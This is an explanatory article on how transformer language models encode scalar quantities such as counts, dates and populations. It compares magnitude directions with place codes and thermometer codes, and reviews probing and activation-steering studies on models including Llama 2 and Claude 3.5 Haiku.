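# Place codes and magnitude directions: two ways transformers represent scalar quantities

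## Scalar quantities inside a transformer and the two codes

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind current large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes those lists through a stack of layers to predict the next token. Good predictions often depend on a quantity that isn't stated in the text, such as the number of characters already on the current line, the year a story has reached, or the size of an animal. Each of these is a scalar quantity, a property with a single value on an ordered scale. An ordinary computer program would store that value in a variable, but a transformer has to represent it in its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output.

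Researchers have found two main ways that transformers represent scalar quantities. With a magnitude direction, the activation moves steadily further along one fixed direction as the value grows. With a place code, several features each respond most to their own range of values, and the set of active features indicates the value. The choice of code affects how finely a model can separate nearby values, how much of the activation space the quantity takes up, and which calculations are easy. It also matters for reading the value out of the model or changing it.

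### How a transformer holds information

A transformer keeps one running vector, the residual stream, at every token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Each layer reads from it through a linear projection and adds its result back in. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Rotating the whole space, along with every weight matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Individual coordinates therefore have no special meaning, so people look for a quantity in directions and subspaces of the stream.

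Feed-forward layers apply a nonlinear function to each position separately. Attention layers carry information between positions through several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a query vector from the current position and a key vector from each position it can draw on, then takes the dot product of the query with every key (the sum of the products of matching coordinates). The head turns these dot products into weights that determine how much it copies from each position (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*). For vectors of a given length, the dot product is largest when they point the same way, which makes attention a natural place to compare two stored quantities.

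Transformers also normalise the stream before a layer reads it, rescaling the vector to a standard size. Zhang and colleagues omit this step from their equations, as interpretability work often does, but it matters for scalar quantities. The layer receives the vector's direction but not its raw length, so a value stored as distance along a direction reaches the layer only in proportion to everything else in the stream.

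A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, and in the usual picture each feature has its own direction. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah gives two rules for this picture: features combine by adding their vectors, and a feature becomes more intense as its vector gets longer. Neither rule limits a feature to one dimension, and Olah concedes that earlier writing from the same team had confused following these rules with being one-dimensional. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) define a feature more formally, as a function that maps a subset of inputs to vectors of a given dimension. Their first example is a one-dimensional feature for a scalar quantity, the function that maps an integer token to its value.

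Models can use far more features than the residual stream has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found that small networks store the extra features along nearly perpendicular directions, which they called superposition. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, activating one feature also activates others a little, an effect called interference. According to the paper, superposition works when features are sparse, meaning that most of them are off most of the time.

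To recover features from the mixture, researchers train a sparse dictionary, a large set of learned features, only a few of which are used to reconstruct each activation. The standard tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to minimize reconstruction error plus, in Engels and colleagues' formulation, a penalty on the number of active features. A crosscoder does the same across several layers at once. A probe is a simpler tool, a small model, often a linear regression, that learns to predict a known quantity from activations. Steering means changing the activations during a run to change the output, typically by adding a vector.

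### One count, written two ways

One example of a scalar quantity is a count x from 1 to 150, the range that *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) used to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, keeps track of the characters in a line. We write v(x) for the count's contribution to the residual stream, which in practice is the average activation over many texts in which the count is x.

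For a magnitude direction the formula is

v(x) = b + g(x)u

Here b is a fixed starting point, u is a fixed direction of length one, and g is any function that increases with x. If g(x) = x, each additional character moves the activation by the same amount. If g(x) is the logarithm of x, the steps shrink as x grows, and the step from 1 to 2 is about a hundred times longer than the step from 149 to 150. Both versions count as magnitude directions because the count changes only the distance moved along u.

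For a place code the formula is a sum over features:

v(x) = f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

Each feature i has its own direction dᵢ and its own response fᵢ(x). A plot of that response against x is the feature's tuning curve, and in a place code the tuning curve is bell-shaped, with a peak at some preferred count and a decline on both sides. Suppose there are ten features with peaks at 8, 23, 38 and so on up to 143, and let each response follow fᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − cᵢ)²/128), where cᵢ is the position of the peak. At a count of 42 the feature that peaks at 38 responds at 0.88, the one that peaks at 53 at 0.39, the one that peaks at 23 at 0.06, and the other seven stay below 0.01. Four characters later the same two leading features stand at 0.61 and 0.68. Nothing has grown overall. Activity has passed from one feature to its neighbour. (Real tuning curves need not be evenly spaced or equally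 wide; these are only convenient numbers.)

The term "magnitude" can mislead here because every feature has a magnitude, which is how active it is. In the place code, a stronger response from the feature at 38 means that the count is closer to 38 or that the whole representation is more intense, not that the count is larger. Olah's second rule makes the same distinction for multidimensional features, where scaling the vector changes its intensity and only a change of angle can change its meaning. By contrast, moving further out along a magnitude direction changes the value itself.

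### A straight segment and a curve

As x goes from 1 to 150, v(x) traces a path through activation space, which interpretability researchers call a feature manifold (for two quantities at once it would be a surface). For the magnitude direction, the path is a straight segment from b + g(1)u to b + g(150)u. Changing g changes the spacing of the 150 points but cannot bend the line. In the neuroscience review *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) make the same observation about a single neuron whose firing rises steadily with a stimulus. Reshaping its tuning curve only redistributes the points.

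The place code traces a curve as the count increases. The vector points mostly along d₃ near a count of 38, d₄ near 53, and d₅ near 68. If these directions are clearly different, no straight line passes close to all of them, so the path has to keep turning.

The count itself has one dimension in both codes, because a single number fixes the position on the curve. The curve's embedding dimension is the number of linear dimensions needed to contain it after subtracting the average. This is also one for the magnitude direction, but it can be as high as ten for the ten-feature place code. At the extreme, 150 features that each fire at exactly one count, all in perpendicular directions, would need 149 dimensions.

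The width of the tuning curves affects the shape of the path as much as their number does. Kriegeskorte and Wei work this out for the orientation of an edge, which repeats every half turn. Narrow tuning curves spread the path over many dimensions, while wide ones produce something close to a circle that lies almost entirely in two dimensions. Engels and colleagues found such circles in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, which arrange the days of the week in order around a ring and so use two dimensions to represent one value. The directions dᵢ also need not be perpendicular. When a network packs many of them into few dimensions, the similarity between the vectors for two counts can fall as the counts get further apart, turn negative and then rise again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing.

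### The thermometer code

The thermometer code is an exception to half of the rule that a curved path means a place code and a straight path means features that simply grow. Its features switch on one after another as the value increases, and then stay on. *Beyond the Hamming Cliff* (2026), a comparison of ways to encode numbers for spiking neural networks, defines the code for N values as a string of N − 1 bits, with ones up to the value and zeros after it. A count from 1 to 150 therefore needs 149 features. Feature k turns on when the count exceeds k, so a count of 42 has the first 41 features on. Neural-network models of number sense have long used thermometer codes. *A Neural Model of Number Comparison with Surprisingly Robust Generalization* (2022) traces them to work by Zorzi and Butterworth in 1999, and notes that they are attractive for comparing sizes because the active set for a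 smaller number is always part of the active set for a larger one.

No feature in this code declines as the count grows, so none has a preferred value, but the vector's path is still not straight. Going from 1 to 2 switches on the first feature and moves the vector one unit along that feature's direction. Going from 2 to 3 moves it one unit along the second feature's direction. If the feature directions are perpendicular, the vector is now √2 from where it began, rather than the 2 it would be on a straight path. The path turns a right angle at every count and uses all 149 dimensions.

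A smoother version behaves in much the same way. Kriegeskorte and Wei consider neurons with identical S-shaped tuning curves and evenly spread thresholds. The distance between the neural responses to two values grows in proportion to the gap between the values as long as the gap fits within the rise of one tuning curve. Beyond that, it grows as the square root of the gap. With bell-shaped tuning, the distance stops growing once the two values activate separate sets of features, because the overlap can't shrink any further.

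The table compares the codes using the running example. It gives the distance from the vector for 38 to the vectors for four larger counts, in units of the distance from 38 to 53. It assumes perpendicular feature directions for the thermometer code and the place code.

| Code | 53 | 68 | 98 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude direction, g(x) = x | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Thermometer code, 149 features | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 2.45 |
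| Place code, ten features | 1 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.22 |

To the place code 98 and 128 are equally far from 38. The other two codes keep the order of the counts in their distances, however large the gap. (Distances between immediate neighbours are another matter, and they bear on Fisher information, a measure of how well a noisy code separates a value from the values next to it.)

Similarity scores can fail to show the bends in a code's path. *Computing with Residue Numbers in High-Dimensional Representation* (2023) uses a thermometer code with −1 in place of 0 and plots the cosine similarity between its code words, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. The similarity falls linearly as the gap between values widens, although the path bends as much as it does with 0s. The thermometer code with 0s and 1s also contains a magnitude direction, since its 149 responses sum to exactly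 x − 1. It differs from a pure magnitude direction because the vector also varies in the other 148 dimensions.

"Curved" and "place-coded" are different claims. Anyone with the activations can check whether the path is curved, but place coding is a claim about how particular features are tuned, which is harder to establish. Kriegeskorte and Wei show that one geometry is compatible with many sets of tuning curves, because rotating all the points changes how each neuron responds but preserves the distances between them. A brain's neurons provide a fixed set of axes. The residual stream has no such axes, so the tuning curves belong to whichever features researchers pick out, usually with a sparse dictionary.

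The thermometer code shows how much that choice can matter. The response of feature 41 minus the response of feature 42 is a very narrow bump, equal to 1 when the count is exactly 42 and 0 otherwise. The same activations can therefore also be described with features that each respond to a single count, though the directions of these features are no longer perpendicular. Only one of them is active at a time, whereas the thermometer code has all 149 features active at a count of 150, so a training objective that penalises active features might well favour the bumps. Bell-shaped features in a dictionary are good evidence that the path bends, but deciding between a place code and a thermometer code also requires checking the distances between points on the path.

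### Where the distinction comes from

Neuroscientists drew this distinction long before anyone looked for it in language models. Groh (2001), in *Converting neural signals from place codes to rate codes*, uses "place code" for an array of neurons that each respond best to a different value of some parameter. In a rate code, neurons fire more as the value increases. Many sensory signals are place codes, while commands to muscles are rate codes, with more total firing producing more force. The brain therefore often has to convert place codes into rate codes to act on what it senses.

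Animal brains contain both kinds of tuning. Kriegeskorte and Wei cite a fly neuron, H1, whose response rises steadily with visual contrast. They also cite bell-shaped tuning for spatial frequency (how fine a striped pattern is) in the primary visual cortex and for the speed of moving objects in the visual area MT. The best-known example of bell-shaped tuning is for location. Place cells in the hippocampus fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky gave the first evidence for them in 1971, using electrodes in the brains of 23 rats, as The Psychologist recounts. A single brain region can use both codes. Lee and Groh (2014), in *Different Stimuli, Different Spatial Codes*, recorded from the superior colliculus of monkeys, a structure that guides eye movements. Its neurons had bounded receptive fields for the location of things seen and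 an open-ended rate code for the location of sounds.

In animals, the evidence on counting is contested. Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, found neurons in the monkey parietal cortex whose activity tracked the number of items on display in a graded way, from 2 to 32. Viswanathan and Nieder later reported neurons in untrained monkeys that each preferred a particular number between 1 and 5. Chen and Verguts (2013), in *Spontaneous summation or numerosity-selective coding?*, questioned this interpretation. They simulated neurons whose responses only rose or only fell with number, added noise, and applied the same analysis. It classified some of the simulated neurons as "tuned" to 2, 3 or 4, and their averaged tuning curves peaked in the middle, although no simulated neuron had a preferred number.

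## Magnitude directions: one axis that carries the value

With a magnitude direction, v(x) = b + g(x)u, and taking the dot product with u gives g(x) plus a constant. Because g always increases, each result corresponds to just one x, so a single dot product is enough to read the value. Changing the value takes a single vector addition. If x is a year and g(x) = x/10, adding 3u to the activation for 1902 gives the activation for 1932.

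Researchers can test both operations on a real model. A probe should recover the quantity from one direction, even for items it wasn't trained on. Pushing the activation along that direction should raise the quantity in the model's answer, pushing it the other way should lower it, and a bigger push should have a bigger effect. A stricter version of the claim also requires that nothing outside the direction carry additional information about the value, and that a push along the birth-year axis not change the model's answers about the elevation of towns. There is good evidence that such directions exist and affect output, but much weaker evidence that a quantity takes up only one dimension or has an axis to itself.

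### Place and date in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether Meta's Llama 2 models represent location and time. They ran the models on six sets of roughly 20,000 to 40,000 names each: places in the world, in the United States and in New York City, historical figures, works of art and entertainment, and news headlines. A linear regression then predicted coordinates or a date from the residual stream at the last token of each name. They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. In the largest model, with 70 billion parameters (learned weights), R² was 0.91 for places in the world, 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died, and 0.36 for New York City, where most of the places are obscure. A probe with a hidden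 layer of 256 neurons, which can fit curved relationships, improved R² by less than 0.02 on every set, though a linear probe can also succeed when the values are represented along some curves.

A regression could produce these numbers even if the model had only a separate feature for each country and nothing resembling latitude, because it could weight each feature by that country's latitude. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries or centuries out of the regression's training. They scored each prediction by the share of entities whose predictions fell closer to the true location or date than its own did, so random guessing gives 0.5. Leaving out a country raised the error for its places from 0.07 to 0.16, and the missing countries landed in the right relative position but the wrong absolute one. Leaving out a century of historical figures barely changed the error (0.115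 against 0.119). The case for a continuous axis is therefore stronger for dates than for places.

Gurnee and Tegmark also found a neuron in the 7-billion-parameter model whose activity correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Fixing the neuron's activity at different levels changed the decade the model predicted for a famous work. However, they conjectured that the model has a mesh of reference points at several scales and represents each place or date as a combination of the nearest ones, which is closer to a place code than to a plain number line.

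### Linear and monotonic representation

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, gave the idea of a magnitude axis a formal definition and then tested whether moving along the axis changes a model's answers. Take any two items i and j, such as two people, with different quantities qᵢ and qⱼ, and write rᵢ and rⱼ for the vectors that represent them. The model represents the property linearly if there is a steering vector u such that

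rᵢ − rⱼ = αᵢⱼu

The published definition requires αᵢⱼ to be positive. That can't hold for both orders of a pair, since swapping i and j flips the sign, so it makes more sense to allow negative values as well. Linearity then puts all the items on one line but doesn't determine their order along it.

Monotonic representation also requires items with larger quantities to lie further along u. That is, α_hj > αᵢⱼ for any three items with q_h > qᵢ > qⱼ. In the notation of the magnitude direction, α_hj is g(q_h) − g(qⱼ), so this condition means that g is increasing.

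No two real people satisfy the definition exactly, because the vectors for their names differ in much more than year of birth. Heinzerling and Inui therefore built an ordered series from one person's representation by adding larger and larger multiples of u, and checked whether the year in the model's answer increased as the multiples did.

### Reading the value out

To find candidates for u, they first chose six common properties from Wikidata, a public database of facts: birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude. For each property, they sampled 1,000 well-known entities and asked the model about each one, for instance what year Karl Popper was born. They recorded the model's answer and the activation at the last token of the name, about 30% of the way through the layers. They fit the regression to predict the model's answer, whether or not it was correct.

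They used partial least squares regression (PLS), which finds directions along which activations vary together with a chosen target, here the quantity in the answer. The more common principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which activations vary most, whatever causes the variation. Each PLS direction is a component, and the regression predicts the target from a weighted sum of the first k components.

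In Llama 2 13B, whose hidden states have 5,120 dimensions, seven components predicted birth years with an R² of 0.91. Regressions on shuffled answers or random vectors showed no predictive relationship. Across four models (Llama 2 7B and 13B, Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B), two or three components reached 80% of the best fit for each property, and two to six reached 95%. One component was usually not enough. For birth years in Llama 2 13B, it reached between 50% and 60% of the best R².

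Heinzerling and Inui conclude that the subspaces are low-dimensional but not one-dimensional, and that editing them along a single direction is probably too simple. (They also use the word "direction" for a subspace of several dimensions, so the paper can seem to support a single axis more than its results do.) However, a weighted sum of seven projections is itself a projection onto one vector, so the fitted regression still predicts the value from a single direction. The components after the first may carry more information about the value, or they may only cancel out unrelated properties that the first component picks up by accident. The number of components alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

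Models represent some quantities in nearly one dimension. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) examines how models track the order in which a text introduces its entities. The first PCA component and the first PLS component each contained almost all the information about an entity's place in that order.

### Pushing along the axis

Heinzerling and Inui intervened by adding multiples of a component to the activations in a window of five layers and up to four tokens around the name. They used 80 step sizes, covering a range based on the training data. Without any edit, Llama 2 13B correctly gives 1902 as Popper's year of birth. As they moved the activations further along the fifth component, the answer changed to 1929, 1957, 1964, 1968 and finally 2012. In the other direction, it fell to 1882 and then 1880.

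The first component predicts birth years best, but it worked less well for editing than the fifth. Pushing upward along the first component gave 1929, 1932 and 1941, but pushing downward gave 1887, 1882, then 1619, then years in the 1800s again. The rank correlation between the size of the push and the year in the answer was 0.91 for the first component and 0.98 for the fifth.

The results for population were stranger. The model originally put the population of Zittau, a German town, at 40,000. One step up the population axis raised this to 10 million, and further steps produced long plateaus at 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion, roughly the populations of China and the Earth. Heinzerling and Inui suspect that the model defaults to numbers that are common in its training data, and that the way it splits numbers into tokens also contributes. Zittau still has a rank correlation of 0.98, because that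 score measures only whether the answers come in the right order.

The table sets the regression results for Llama 2 13B beside the mean rank correlation over 100 entities that the regression had not seen.

| Property | Best R² | Components for best R² | Components for 95% of it | Mean rank correlation when pushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 7 | 4 | 0.84 |
| Population | 0.79 | 5 | 4 | 0.65 |
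| Longitude | 0.79 | 17 | 6 | 0.55 |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 3 | 2 | 0.88 |

A direction that fit a quantity well did not always control it well. Elevation had by far the worst fit but the most orderly response when activations were pushed along its direction. Longitude had a good fit but a less orderly response, perhaps partly because it wraps around. Places at 179° east and 179° west are two degrees of longitude apart, but a single axis that increases from west to east puts them at opposite ends.

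### Side effects and a generic size axis

Heinzerling and Inui then pushed along the axis for one property while asking about another. In Llama 2 13B, the mean rank correlation was 0.85 when the question matched the axis and 0.58 when it didn't. For example, pushing along the birth-year axis also changed the death years the model gave, with a correlation of 0.68. In the 7B model the gap was smaller, at 0.65 against 0.53.

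They hypothesize that the smaller model may have a shared subspace running from "small" to "large", which the context turns into years, metres or inhabitants. The larger model might combine a generic subspace like this with more specific ones. They also point out that some side effects are reasonable, since a person born fifty years later should usually die later too.

Interference between separate axes in superposition could also produce side effects. If the axes for birth year and elevation met at 80° instead of 90°, each push along the first would also move the activation about a sixth as far along the second. Rank correlations can't easily distinguish interference from a shared axis, because they measure how consistently an answer rises but not how far. A score of 0.58 is compatible with either one axis for everything or slight overlap between many. Heinzerling and Inui ask whether a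 push that adds 100 years to a birth date also adds 100 metres to an elevation, or instead adds an amount that is large for an elevation. An answer would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Tests of a shared axis

Since then, several groups have looked for a common axis in newer models, and none has found one that works for every quantity. In *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) followed up on the side effects in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They trained a PLS regression on one property and applied it to activations from questions about another. If one axis encoded every kind of size, a regression for area should rank towns by population about as well as it ranks them by area. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average strength of the correlation was 0.82 within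 a property and only 0.25 between properties.

Some pairs overlapped much more than this average. The regression for the year people started working predicted their birth years better than the regression for birth years did. Area and population overlapped unevenly. After correcting for the true areas, predictions from the area regression in Llama 3.1 8B still correlated with population at more than 0.4, while the equivalent correlation for the population regression stayed below 0.3. Takagi and colleagues suggest that models store commonly mentioned properties more strongly, and that less common ones get mixed up with them. The newer models seem to have families of overlapping axes, which would explain much of what Heinzerling and Inui saw without assuming a single generic scale.

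There is also a theoretical reason to expect separate axes. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, considers N items in a hidden order, each with a vector hᵢ, and a model that compares them by their scores sᵢ = w·hᵢ, where w is a fixed direction of length one. Training only covers neighbours, and it requires each item to score at least γ more than the one before it. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, favours the solution with the smallest total of squared lengths ‖hᵢ‖². Any part of hᵢ perpendicular to w makes the vector longer without changing its score, so the cheapest solution has no such part, and every item lies on the line through w. Gaps wider than γ are also wasteful. The result is an evenly spaced line centred on zero:

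sᵢ = γ(i − (N − 1)/2), for i = 0, 1, …, N − 1

One-layer transformers trained on neighbouring pairs came close to this. With 15 items, position along the main axis correlated with true rank at 0.96, and the networks could also compare distant pairs that never appeared in training. However, the arrangement decayed as training continued. The items at the two ends were also further out than even spacing would put them. Singh attributes this to their having one neighbour instead of two, but the constraints in the proof already include that fact and still give equal gaps. The real training loss is a more likely cause, because it keeps falling as gaps widen past γ. Gaps near the ends are easier to widen because fewer items have to move outward.

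The argument does not imply that two unrelated orders share the same w. Singh tested whether they do in Qwen2.5-1.5B by fitting separate linear probes to digits, months and size adjectives from "tiny" to "gigantic". The probe directions were nearly perpendicular at every layer, with cosine similarities below 0.2. This is weaker evidence for separate axes than it looks, because ten digits or twelve months are too few to determine a direction in a space of more than a thousand dimensions. The probes could be nearly perpendicular even if the orders shared an axis.

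Even different ways of writing the same number raise this problem. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) trained probes to predict the logarithm of a number from models' activations. For Mistral 7B, a single linear probe trained on both ordinary decimals and scientific notation had an R² above 0.998. A probe trained only on decimals had an R² of just 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on decimals. The joint probe may have found a common axis that training on one notation does not fully determine, which is roughly how the researchers explain the poor transfer. But it could also have summed two separate directions, one for each notation. Gurnee and Tegmark raised the same concern about the latitudes of cities and landmarks, although their probes mostly worked on types of place left out of training.

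Transformers also seem to represent the same amount differently when the unit changes. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) studied numbers, durations and distances in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Activations for equal amounts in different units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes", were less alike than activations for different amounts in the same unit. This rules out a representation that discards the unit, but the models could still have a shared axis for duration, because the comparison used the whole activation, and the words "seconds" and "minutes" differ in many ways unrelated to length of time.

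### Whether models use the axis to compare

Newer work also studies how models use a quantity, not just how they recall it. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, asked Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B which of two people was born first. They then added the first PLS component for birth year to the activation at the second name. This flipped the models' answers more often than adding a random vector did, and the same method worked for death years in Llama 3. It worked less well for latitude, but Llama 3 was right about latitudes only 56% of the time before the intervention. The measure counted every changed answer, including changes in the wrong direction, so the results show that the axis affects the comparison but not that it works as an ordered scale.

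The effect disappeared about halfway through the layers. Cacioli found a similar pattern with numbers. At layer 5 of Llama 3 8B, pushing along the magnitude direction changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points, four times as much as pushing in a random direction. At layer 23, where the activations were arranged most clearly by size, the same push did little more than a random one. The model may therefore no longer use a late layer's number line for the comparison, or it may use it in a way that a straight push doesn't disturb.

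Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues make the most detailed case for a single axis in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (September 2026). They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. Halfway through the network, the activations for different numbers lie on a curve, much as character counts do in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But they also found one straight direction along which position rises with the number and which affects the result of the comparison. They tested it by copying the part of an activation that lies along this direction from one run of the model into another. When a copy of this general kind succeeds, activations from a run on 60 and 10 make a model that is reading 3 and 10 answer 3, because the model treats the first number as the larger one but still prints the number in its own prompt.

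By the time the model compares the two numbers, it represents them along two nearly perpendicular directions, one for each, so the axis is not general even within this task. Hindupur and colleagues also note that they showed these directions are sufficient to change the answer, but not that they are necessary to produce it. The two-digit numbers in each pair were always at least ten apart, and so began with different digits, which means a coarse axis would have been enough. The experiment doesn't show whether the model needs the curve to tell 57 from 58.

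## Place codes: a family of features, each tuned to a range

Some tasks depend on telling neighbouring values apart. In text with a fixed line width, for example, a ten-character word fits on a line with ten characters left but not on a line with nine. In work first published in October 2025, Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles line breaks in such text and found the clearest example so far of a place code in a language model.

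### Ten features and a twisting curve

The test text was ordinary prose with its line breaks replaced by new ones at word boundaries, so that no line was longer than a set width. The widths ran from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five. The text doesn't include the width, and tokens aren't labelled with their lengths, so the model has to infer the width from earlier lines and count the characters since the last break. By the third line, Haiku gave a high probability to line breaks in the right places, whatever the width.

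The researchers first tried linear regression probes but made little progress, partly because they were probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They made more progress with a crosscoder of ten million features. In one test sentence, the last word, "called", ends 42 characters into its line. Two features that seemed to track position were active on that word, one for character counts of roughly 35 to 55 and the other for 45 to 65. To find the rest of the family, the researchers averaged every feature's activity at each count and kept those whose averages changed smoothly and substantially with the count. This filter would also have kept a feature whose activity simply grew with the count.

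Ten features passed, and their activity rises and falls in sequence along the line. Two of them are active at most counts, and sometimes three. The tuning curves widen as the count increases, so the features for the end of a long line each cover a larger range than those for its beginning. Animals' number perception has the same property.

To see the shape of the whole representation, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150 and ran a principal component analysis on the 150 averages. It took six components to capture 95% of the variance, whereas one would capture all of it if the averages lay on a straight line. Even so, a linear probe can predict the count with an R² of 0.985. The averages trace a curve that looks like a helix in the first three components and twists in a more complicated way in the next three.

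The ten features account for nearly all of this curve. When the researchers rebuilt each activation from those features alone and averaged the results for each count, the new curve stayed close to the original. It had slight kinks near the feature directions, as a curve does when it is made by joining a few simpler pieces. Ten directions are enough for 150 counts because a count between two peaks activates both neighbouring features, in proportions that show where it lies between them.

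Bell-shaped features alone can't rule out a thermometer code, but the distances between the averages for different counts can. Haiku's averages have similar lengths, and their similarity rises again when the gap between counts is large (ringing). The averages for some distant counts are therefore closer together than those for some nearer counts, which a thermometer code doesn't allow.

### Changing the count inside the model

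A curve in the averages could be a by-product that the model never uses. Gurnee and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they deleted the subspace by zeroing the activation's projection onto the top few components in one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse when the next token was a line break and hardly changed otherwise. For comparison, they also deleted a random subspace of the same size. Other features might share the count's dimensions and be damaged by the deletion too. The researchers think this is less of a concern here, because the count is active on so many tokens that it leaves little room for other features in the same space.

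The second test changed the count instead of removing it. The sentence that ends in "called" has a line width of 50, and the natural next word is "aluminum". With its space and full stop, the word needs ten characters, and only eight remain. If a is the activation, v(42) the average for the true count and v(c) the average for some other count, the edited activation is

a′ = a − v(42) + v(c)

The researchers made this change in three adjacent early layers, on "called" and on the word before it, using a count six lower for the earlier word to keep the two consistent. Changing c changed whether the model broke the line or continued it. Swapping only the part of the average in the six-dimensional subspace was enough to produce this effect.

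These experiments are good evidence that the model uses the position on the curve. They are weaker evidence for the division into ten features, because each swap moves the whole group of features from one normal combination of activities to another. Dividing the same subspace into seven or thirty features would predict the same results.

Haiku represents several other quantities in a similar way. Gurnee and colleagues found families of features for line width, characters remaining, and rows and columns in tables. The features for the length of a single token are less tidy. They respond to overlapping groups of short, medium and long words, and some common tokens don't activate any of them.

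### Line position in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the experiment on open-weight models. The researchers wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, measured how often each model predicted the line breaks, and trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the character count.

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe R² (layer) | Variance in first three components |
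|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 (11) | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 (5) | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not reported | 0.79 (5) | 97% |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 0.74 (3) | 95% |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 (6) | 97% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% (Gemma-3 family) | 0.49 (18) | 98% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (GPT-2 family) | 0.36 (6) | 79% |

Model size doesn't explain the differences, since Pythia-410m predicted over three times as many line breaks as the larger GPT-2 XL. T-Tech suggests that the training data matter more, in particular how much text with fixed-width lines a model has seen. The probe's accuracy also doesn't track how well a model predicts line breaks very closely. The two Pythia models have almost the same R², but one predicts nearly twice as many breaks as the other, and Gemma-3-4B has a poor probe score although its family is good at the task.

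T-Tech also looked at features from existing sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2. Many of the features that varied most with position had hill-shaped tuning curves. One Llama feature peaks at about 62 characters, and one Gemma feature at about 69. The peaks of the top 20 features covered nearly the whole line in all three models, though GPT-2's tuning curves were messier and its features were concentrated towards the two ends. In Llama and Gemma, the space spanned by the selected features' directions contained almost all of the curve. This test is weaker than the one on Haiku because it doesn't measure whether the features' actual activities reproduce the curve.

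T-Tech also used only one line width, 150 characters, so a count of 62 always means that about 88 characters remain, and a feature that peaks there might be tracking the distance to the end of the line. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the width. In T-Tech's stronger models, the curve makes almost exactly one turn in its first two components over the length of a line (the fitted period is about 155 characters). Repeating the analysis at a width of 80 would show whether that period depends on the line width. T-Tech didn't intervene on the activations, so we don't yet know whether these models use their curves as Haiku does.

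### Brackets, indentation, tables and numbers

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for the same structure in other quantities. They tested Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B on the nesting depth of brackets (0 to 10), the indentation level of Python code (0 to 5), the row and column of a table cell, and the order of magnitude of numbers in web text. According to the paper, features tile the range only for bracket depth and table columns, because a model can compute these from the token itself. Indentation and table rows require information from several positions. For these two quantities, the averages usually needed more dimensions, and the features mostly picked out the first value. Bassi and Tomar found no orderly family for order of magnitude.

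The explanation is hard to accept. An opening bracket is the same token at depth 1 and depth 7, so its depth depends on the brackets before it, and the vertical bar that separates table cells is the same token in every column. Haiku's character count depends on every token since the last line break, and it has the cleanest tiling found so far.

The evidence for tiling is also thin. For brackets and columns, a single component holds over 90% of the variance in the averages, whereas Haiku's curve needed six components to reach 95%. A path that fits almost entirely into one component is nearly straight, as a magnitude direction would be, yet the paper treats this result as a replication of Haiku's curve. In Gemma-2-2B the averages for bracket depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, so the main axis mostly separates depth 0 from everything else. The paper illustrates tiling with three features,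 none of which peaks at a middle depth: one responds at depth 0, one grows steadily with depth, and one peaks at the greatest depth.

Bassi and Tomar call a feature selective if its peak is more than three times its mean response, a test that a detector for depth 0 passes as easily as a detector for depth 5. In Gemma-2-2B, 15 of the top 20 features passed it for brackets, but so did 12 of 20 for numbers. They stress that none of the number features rose or fell steadily, but the features of a place code aren't supposed to. The better sign of failure is that the tuning curves for numbers were erratic. (Their counts of selective features leave out table columns, the other supposed success.)

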